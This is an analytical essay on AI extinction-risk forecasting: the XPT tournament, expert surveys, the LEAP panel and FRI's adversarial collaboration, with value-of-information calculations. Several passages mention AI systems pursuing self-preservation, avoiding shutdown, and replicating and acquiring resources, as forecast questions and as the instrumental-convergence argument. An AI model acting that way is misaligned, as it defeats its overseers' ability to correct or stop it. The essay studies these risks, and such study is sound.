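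McCluskey understood the skeptics' doubts. To someone who followed AI through the headlines, the field had been overhyped for 75 years and had always seemed about thirty years from success. The internet had also done less for economic growth than some people had predicted. After spending so much time among people who took AI seriously, McCluskey was surprised by these doubts and had no good answer ready. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey describes an impression that the share of human cognition AI could replace had risen from under 1% to around 10% in a decade, but admits failing to find solid evidence for it.

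McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, this person began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspects the person had other objections that never came up. A forecaster with five objections who hears a good answer to one may reasonably keep almost the same estimate.

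Hearing the other side's reasons can also make people trust its judgment less. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament's results. McCluskey's account was his strongest reason for not lowering it further. Alexander was somewhat inclined to defer to unnamed experts, but much less so after learning what some participants had argued.

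Poor discussion is unlikely to be the main reason so few people changed their minds. FRI found little change even among the most active participants, though they may have had the firmest views. Karger followed the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing". Even so, Karger believes the participants engaged more deeply than those in any earlier study of these risks. In FRI's 2023 follow-up, people spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk, by Karger's estimate, and their views still barely converged.

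## Surveys and later panels: does the gap depend on who is asked?

Recruitment could explain both the gap and the stalemate. FRI may have recruited experts who were already worried about AI and superforecasters who weren't. In that case, the gap would reflect who was recruited more than any difference in knowledge or skill, and other samples of experts should give estimates closer to the superforecasters'.

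### Who joined and who stayed

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity, so the imbalance probably raised the experts' median risk estimate.

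There is a limit to how far meetup attendees can have raised each group's median. If every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, removing the 42% who had been would lower the experts' median to the 29th percentile of the whole expert group. Under the same assumption, removing the 9% of superforecasters who had been would lower their median only to about the 46th percentile. The true shifts must be smaller, because some people who go to these meetups worry less than some who don't. The 42% covers experts from every field, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

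The nuclear forecasts fit this explanation less well. Ord, a prominent effective altruist, put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. The same reader expected a group with so many effective altruists to give a similarly low figure, but the nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone. Perhaps few of those ten or so specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup. Still, the experts as a group were not simply repeating the movement's best-known estimates.

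Dropout was also uneven, at 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters. This could have raised the experts' estimate if those who thought the risks were small were more likely to lose interest in a four-month project about human extinction. FRI's survey after the tournament provides limited evidence against this. In both groups, the people who answered it had a lower median than the full group, so those who didn't answer tended to be more worried. Skipping a survey after the prizes have gone is different from quitting halfway through the tournament, but no better evidence shows that dropout raised the experts' estimate.

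One commenter suspects a subtler selection effect, in which scientists who agree to join a forecasting tournament may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Joining is an odd thing for a working scientist to do, whereas superforecasters already think of themselves as people who spend their evenings on such tournaments. The commenter proposes giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a third group. If the academics who volunteered also gave high estimates, willingness to volunteer would explain the AI experts' high estimates better than expertise would.

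The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research papers, evaluated the tournament report and suggested more statistical measures and tests. It later used the AI model Claude to compare the report with the published journal article, and concluded that FRI had not acted on several of the larger suggestions, including that one. More tests would help readers judge whether a gap between these particular people is larger than chance would produce, but finding out whether other AI experts would have answered the same way requires asking them.

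### What AI researchers at large said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Respondents did not have to join a team or debate other participants.

These researchers don't seem much less worried than the XPT's experts. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was therefore at least 10% for the question at the top of that range and below 10% for the one at the bottom. The fairest comparison is with the median of 6% among the XPT's AI experts before any discussion.

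Many optimists also gave high estimates. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad, such as extinction.

There are two reasons to discount this. Researchers who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and only about 17% of those contacted had answered the previous round, in 2022. The phrase "outcomes as bad as human extinction" includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

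Forecasts in these surveys depend heavily on the wording and format of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Respondents who named the year by which the tasks milestone would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Since changing "task" to "occupation" can move a forecast by about seventy years, a gap of a few percentage points between two separate surveys is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

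The 2022 round's forecast for the timing of advanced AI was closer to that of the XPT's superforecasters than to that of its AI experts. The round gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. In the same year, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and its AI experts gave 2046. The definitions differ, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, the comparison suggests that the XPT's experts expected advanced AI sooner than their profession did, as one would expect if they came disproportionately from circles that take it seriously.

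A larger sample isn't necessarily better informed. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top conferences answered a newer round of the survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Publishing in machine learning evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress, and a random sample of the profession includes many people who have never thought hard about where the field is going.

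### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how well AI experts know the case for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and the 111 who replied rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety.

Nearly all of them knew the basics of machine learning, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on this argument, which is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because those aims help with almost any goal.

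The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and turn off. They believed it would have no goals of its own and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future systems as agents that would develop a drive for self-preservation. People in the first cluster knew less about safety research, and the most worried people knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

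People who have read more about AI risk may worry more because the reading persuaded them. The correlation could just as easily arise because people who find the danger plausible read about it and those who find it silly don't. The XPT is some evidence against the first explanation, since its superforecasters spent months exposed to the arguments and their median forecast went down.

Field's results also show how much a survey's findings can depend on whom it recruits. Participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship program where Field was working. A survey that recruited half its experts that way would find much lower average agreement.

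Respondents have more in common than the labels suggest, though. While 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two opinions are compatible, and someone who puts the risk at 1% might well hold both.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the XPT, so its experts' higher estimates don't necessarily show greater alarm. They gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, which could include a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

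### Good forecasters who worry more

The superforecasters' low estimate carries weight because of their record. Other forecasters with good records are more worried.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked at the forecasters whom Alexander had singled out for strong results in a 2023 prediction contest. Three of them had given higher estimates of catastrophe or extinction from AI than the average superforecaster: Samotsvety (a small team of forecasters), the Metaculus website and, more tentatively, the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that these people know each other and share a community. The objection to the XPT's experts applies to them as well.

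Thirteen Samotsvety forecasters gave a much higher probability of a takeover by misaligned AI than the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, as an XPT catastrophe must, and Samotsvety assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

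In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September that median was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause. The XPT's AI experts had put the first at 12%, and its experts from all fields had put the second at 20%.

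The match may be so close partly because the models are repeating the tournament's figures, which have been widely available online since 2023. Even so, forecasters with similar short-range accuracy can evidently arrive at very different estimates for the end of the century, so being good at forecasting doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate of AI risk.

### A panel with different experts

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as a mix of much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from a broad range of organizations. FRI chose people a policymaker would be likely to consult, whereas the XPT relied on people willing to sign up for months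 of debate.

Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified through the IARPA contest, and the others by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. LEAP therefore has a different set of experts but draws its superforecasters from much the same pool as before, so it is the best available test of whether recruitment produced the gap.

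The panel takes less effort than the tournament did. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The superforecasters explained their answers more thoroughly, with 47% of their written reasons longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect somewhat faster progress. Among the experts, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar answers, which suggests that technical knowledge of AI doesn't by itself lead people to expect more from it. The public expected less than any of these groups. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%.

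In an early survey, FRI asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress since 2025 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI at first reported as the chance of rapid progress. This was a mistake, because a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. The blogger titotal published an analysis of the error, and FRI corrected its report, according to a comment under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

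By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' forecasts had caught up with the experts' and, on some questions, passed them. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the survey of April and May in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the next survey, in May and June, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last row of the table comes from the second of these surveys.

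| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% |

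AGI here means AI that can outdo strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive fourteen years later than the experts did. The definitions have changed since then, but this seems unlikely to explain all of that reversal.

FRI also asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much.

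They had good reason to change their forecasts. Todd, who sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion a year in July. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

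The superforecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but this alone doesn't show that they also underestimated its effects on the world, including the risk of extinction.

The last two rows of the table suggest where a disagreement might remain. The superforecasters are more hopeful than the experts about AI's overall effect, but they also give a higher probability to a deadly or very costly AI accident or attack. They can imagine AI going wrong, so if they still give low probabilities to catastrophe, they must doubt that an event that kills fifty people would often grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Some panelists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards.

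### The risk question asked again

In its survey of May and June 2026, FRI also repeated the XPT's question about catastrophe, with nearly the same wording and the same death threshold. FRI asked experts, superforecasters and the public, but its summary of the results gives only the experts' medians.

Those are enough to show what happens when one set of experts replaces another. The LEAP figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's article on its dashboard.

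| Median forecast | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9.05% |

In the XPT, the AI experts' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters'. In LEAP, it is 2.3 times as high. Measured in ratios, the gap has shrunk by about half, and the same is true of the forecasts for 2050. The gap for catastrophe from any cause has almost disappeared.

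The forecasts for 2030 hardly changed, but they cover different periods. In 2022 the experts gave a probability of 0.35% over eight years. The LEAP experts gave almost as high a probability over four and a half years, and they made their forecasts when AI systems were far more capable.

That change in AI probably makes the recruitment effect look smaller than it was. If the LEAP experts had answered in October 2022, before ChatGPT, many of them would presumably have given lower numbers than they do now, and the difference between the two sets of experts in the same year would have been larger than the table shows.

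The LEAP experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to suppose different scenarios for 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the median is 10%. This difference is roughly as large as the one between the XPT's two groups, whose estimates were 2.13% and 12%. Someone could therefore have moved from one group's estimate to the other's just by changing their mind about the pace of progress.

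This should have raised the superforecasters' estimates. In 2022, those who answered FRI's follow-up survey put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and the chance of extinction if it arrived at 1%. The LEAP superforecasters give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, or about a 40% chance overall by that year. If they still think AGI would carry a 1% risk of extinction, the part of their extinction estimate that comes from AGI by 2070 has grown from 0.13% to at least 0.4%. The increase may be smaller, because the newer definition of AGI leaves out physical work and is therefore easier to meet.

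The XPT results also allow a rough estimate of the LEAP experts' forecast for extinction. In the XPT, the extinction median was 25% of the catastrophe median among AI experts and 18% among superforecasters. Applying those shares to the LEAP experts' 5% for catastrophe gives between 0.9% and 1.3% for extinction. That is two to three and a half times the superforecasters' 0.38%, compared with nearly eight times for the XPT's experts. If the superforecasters have raised their forecast since 2022, as their forecasts about AGI suggest they should have, the gap is even smaller.

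## The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether the XPT's two sides had disagreed because they never properly heard each other out. It gave a smaller group more time and better conditions for discussion, which should have brought them closer to agreement if so. Eleven members thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity and eleven thought it a serious danger, and FRI asked them to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

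Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration. People who disagree promise to describe each other's views fairly, usually with neutral moderators, and to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. FRI published its results in March 2024, and the journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, each with its own prediction:

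- The two sides haven't engaged with each other enough. If so, their estimates should converge as they come to understand each other's arguments.
- They expect different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree about the risk once both assume the same events.
- They expect different things to happen later in the century or beyond. If so, no event before 2030 would settle much.
- They differ over something broader than AI, such as which kinds of argument to trust. If so, they could agree about most developments in AI and still disagree about the risk.

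The changes in participants' estimates over the eight weeks mainly test the first explanation. Evidence on the other three comes from the forecasts and arguments they wrote during that time.

### Who took part

FRI chose the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and had been good to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for this study, then searched more widely for safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI.

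The two groups don't correspond neatly to superforecasters and AI experts. Rosenberg and colleagues describe everyone in the concerned group as a domain expert, even the generalists, and several members also had strong public forecasting records. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wrote that some of these members had matched or beaten the skeptics' records on short-range geopolitical questions, but still expected the skeptics to do slightly better as a group.

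Both groups were more extreme than their counterparts in the XPT. The skeptics' initial median forecast, 0.10%, was about a quarter of the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. The concerned group's initial median, 25%, was about eight times the XPT AI experts' 3%, though the 2023 question also counted a permanent collapse of civilization. More than half of the XPT's superforecasters would have met the 1% limit for recruiting skeptics, but at least half of its AI experts were far below the 10% that FRI looked for when recruiting the concerned group. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary superforecasters than about ordinary AI experts.

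### Eight weeks of work

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

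Before the discussions, FRI asked the skeptics to do extra reading on AI risk: Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from Open Philanthropy, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a British government research agency.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant for 31. Karger's recollection of 50 to 100 hours fits the skeptics much better than the concerned group. The extra reading explains some of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

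Even the skeptics spent little of their time on the project talking to their opponents. A call every two weeks comes to about four hours per person, and they spent the rest on reading, forum posts, forecasts and the expert sessions. Alexander writes in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) that the two sides argued with each other for 80 hours, but that figure covers all of these activities.

The uneven workload matters because some readers of the XPT results suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying, while others suspected that AI experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI put a lot of effort into exposing skeptics to the arguments for concern, but gave the concerned group no comparable course in the arguments for doubt. The study is therefore a better test of whether more exposure to opposing arguments would change the minds of skeptics than of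 whether it would change the minds of the concerned group.

### How the estimates changed

Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Stage | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
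| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' medians moved by about the same proportion. The skeptics' median rose by a fifth, from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the other group's fell by a fifth, though Alexander made fun of only the skeptics, for moving "all the way" to 0.12%. Neither median came close to 1.8%, the midpoint between the starting medians in log odds.

The skeptics as a group didn't clearly move in either direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell while their median rose, but with only eleven people, one person's small adjustment can shift the median.

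Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going the same way would have been 1 in 32. Something probably pushed these estimates down, but the participants mostly didn't credit the skeptics when they explained their changes.

Three of the six attributed their lower estimates to how governments and the public reacted to AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly figured in their original reasoning. The debate may have contributed to this last change, since skeptics kept arguing that people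 would respond to danger as it appeared.

One of the other three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which didn't necessarily count under the question, so this person may have been just as worried as before. The third gave no reason.

FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating. It can therefore separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of events only by relying on what participants said had changed their minds.

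The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. At the start, the skeptics' estimates of the risk ranged from one in a billion to 3%. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%, which put them much closer to each other than to the typical member of their own group.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

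In a survey after the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared what each group wrote about its own position with what the other group wrote about that position.

Each group identified most of the other's arguments. FRI sorted the skeptics' case for low risk into six arguments, and the concerned group named four of them, including the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence for theories of AI risk. The skeptics named five of the concerned group's six arguments. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote in the voice of an irritated opponent and referred to the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

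A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If they had missed it, the oversight was important, because their own leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. But the omission is weak evidence that they missed it, because each person could name only three arguments in the survey. Rosenberg and colleagues also quote only one concerned participant who used a survey answer on this argument, though two others had made it during the project.

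The exercise was also fairly lenient. FRI itself judged how well the summaries matched, instead of asking each group to grade the other's summaries. During the project, it asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether that group understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or worse. Some satisfied and some dissatisfied participants may have had misunderstandings in mind, since several people complained in their comments that the other group had misread their arguments or got facts wrong.

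A good summary of an argument shows that someone remembers it, but not how seriously they considered whether it was true. An atheist can learn to recite the standard proofs of God's existence without asking which premise fails. To find out whether a skeptic had weighed the case for AI risk, one would want to know which step they rejected, why, and how much their estimate of the risk would rise if they accepted it.

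Some skeptics gave that kind of answer, arguing, for example, that an AI's goals could take many forms and that few would require killing everyone. Others rejected the style of argument. A skeptic called Gus had followed the reasoning about instrumental convergence, but he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to distrust them in general. He may well be right, but someone who distrusts all thought experiments has little reason to examine any one of them closely, and more hours of discussion wouldn't necessarily change that.

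Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the poor-engagement explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study makes it unlikely that these 22 people disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments. It is weaker evidence on whether the participants considered those arguments fairly, and the researchers acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer than two months.

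### What the lack of persuasion is worth

Alexander considered whether the concerned participants had been poor advocates. FRI kept their names private, so outsiders can't judge. Alexander was inclined to trust Open Philanthropy's choice of participants, but reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a lower opinion of the foundation and partly blamed its selection.

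Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about the skeptics instead. One, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in this study, thought it a bad sign for a long, informal argument if careful people spend many hours on it and don't change their minds. The commenter would have drawn a different conclusion if the skeptics had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%, still far below the concerned group's estimate.

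A participant in the study objected that FRI had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed, so failing to convince them was much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two experts in the skeptic group replied that it was still informative that the skeptics' estimates hadn't risen, since closer study could have exposed holes in their early thinking and raised those estimates by a few points.

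Both replies are fair, and the objection weakens the expert's point without refuting it. People chosen for their low estimates had plenty of room to move up, so it is informative that they didn't. But it is less informative if they already held their views firmly, and they had kept their estimates low through four months of the XPT.

The superforecaster then pointed to the XPT, where FRI hadn't selected superforecasters for their views on AI and they hadn't changed their minds either. But the XPT's discussions were patchy. FRI has tried weak engagement with a broad group of superforecasters and strong engagement with a selected group of skeptics, but not strong engagement with a broad group, which would best test the argument. Alexander knows at least ten superforecasters who are very concerned about AI, so the choice of participants could matter a good deal.

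Small changes of mind are also normal in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories. Many of them had new experimental results to argue over, whereas FRI's participants learned little about the future of AI beyond what they read and told each other.

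The March 2026 event at Harvard is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because FRI's skeptics had far more in common with the attendees who had already heard a great deal about AI existential risk than with those who had heard only a little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk, a moderated conversation and audience questions that together lasted about an hour. The average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points among attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject. It rose by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal, and three quarters of them gave the same answer as before.

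The format also favored a shift toward greater worry. Nate Soares, the book's other author, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The moderator raised counterarguments, but no opponent spent equal time arguing that the risk is low. Some people may have felt pressure to report more worry immediately afterwards.

The Harvard questionnaire would also have shown no change in the forecasts of FRI's skeptics. The lowest of its seven probability ranges was "under 5%", and all eleven skeptics started and finished in that range.

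## The search for near-term events that would change minds

To find out how much of the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years, Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for "cruxes", questions whose answers could change their estimates of the risk, that would be resolved by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then calculated how much each answer would change those estimates. One of the best cruxes would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

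### How 250 ideas became 37 questions

FRI's staff and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, many of them in the forum and the video calls. Every two weeks FRI picked about eleven of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked for "flash" forecasts that should take about ten minutes each. This produced 33 flash questions. FRI then worked out four questions in more detail and asked participants to spend about an hour on each:

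- Will evaluators conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation?
- Will AI cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy proposed in 2023?
- Will world output grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070?

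The growth question is the only one of the 37 with a deadline after 2030. The other three in-depth questions also had flash versions, so people sometimes forecast nearly the same thing twice.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI could then calculate their estimate for the case where the event doesn't happen, because a consistent forecaster's numbers satisfy this equation:

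overall estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

### Value of information

A question is a poor crux for someone if neither answer would change their estimate much. It is also a poor crux if the only answer that would change it is one they consider very unlikely. Value of information (VOI) takes account of both. Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and C the event in the crux question. FRI measures how far each answer would move the estimate of U, then averages the two distances, weighted by how likely each answer is:

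VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability estimates. For an updated estimate *q* and an original estimate *p*, it is:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score from reporting *q* instead of *p*, if *q* is the right probability. FRI's figures use base-10 logarithms.

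Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to replicate and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The calculation is:

- If yes: D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.00797
- If no: D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.00267
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

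FRI compares this number with the maximum possible VOI, which is the VOI of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, that maximum is −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.217, so the VOI of Alice's question is 2.08% of the maximum. A low percentage can still represent a substantial change of mind, since Alice's forecast would differ by more than 12 percentage points depending on the answer to her question.

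The maximum possible VOI is much smaller for people who are already nearly certain. It is 0.244 for someone who puts the risk at 25% and 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, about seventy times less. FRI therefore reports both the VOI and its share of the maximum.

### Why skeptics can't expect to become much more worried

A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance that new evidence will ever raise that estimate to 1%. A 15% chance would be too high, because those cases alone would contribute 15% × 1% = 0.15% to the present estimate. Even 10% is consistent only if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever reach *k* times its present value is at most 1 in *k*.

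Under this rule, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising that estimate to 20%. But a concerned participant who puts it at 20% can give up to an 80% chance of one day lowering it to 0.1%, provided they would become almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases.

One skeptic, who had put the risk at one in a hundred million, told another participant that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realized that, by the rule, the forecast was probably too low already, and decided to raise it tenfold.

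Evidence the skeptics consider very unlikely could still raise their estimates a great deal if it turned up. The limit on their VOI applies to how much they can expect their estimates to change, so a low VOI doesn't show that they were stubborn.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer together. FRI therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. FRI measures the disagreement between estimates *p* and *q* by adding D(*p*, *q*) and D(*q*, *p*), which simplifies to:

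disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × log(odds of *p* / odds of *q*)

If VOD is positive, FRI calls the question a convergent crux, and if it is negative, a divergent one.

The two people in a pair usually disagree about how likely the event is, so FRI calculates their expected disagreement using a compromise probability, which it gets from the geometric mean of their odds. The autonomy question is whether evaluators will find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid deactivation. When FRI ranked all pairs by the share of their disagreement this question removed, the middle pair was a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, so the compromise is 22.2%.

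| | Probability | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement (log measure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected afterwards | | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

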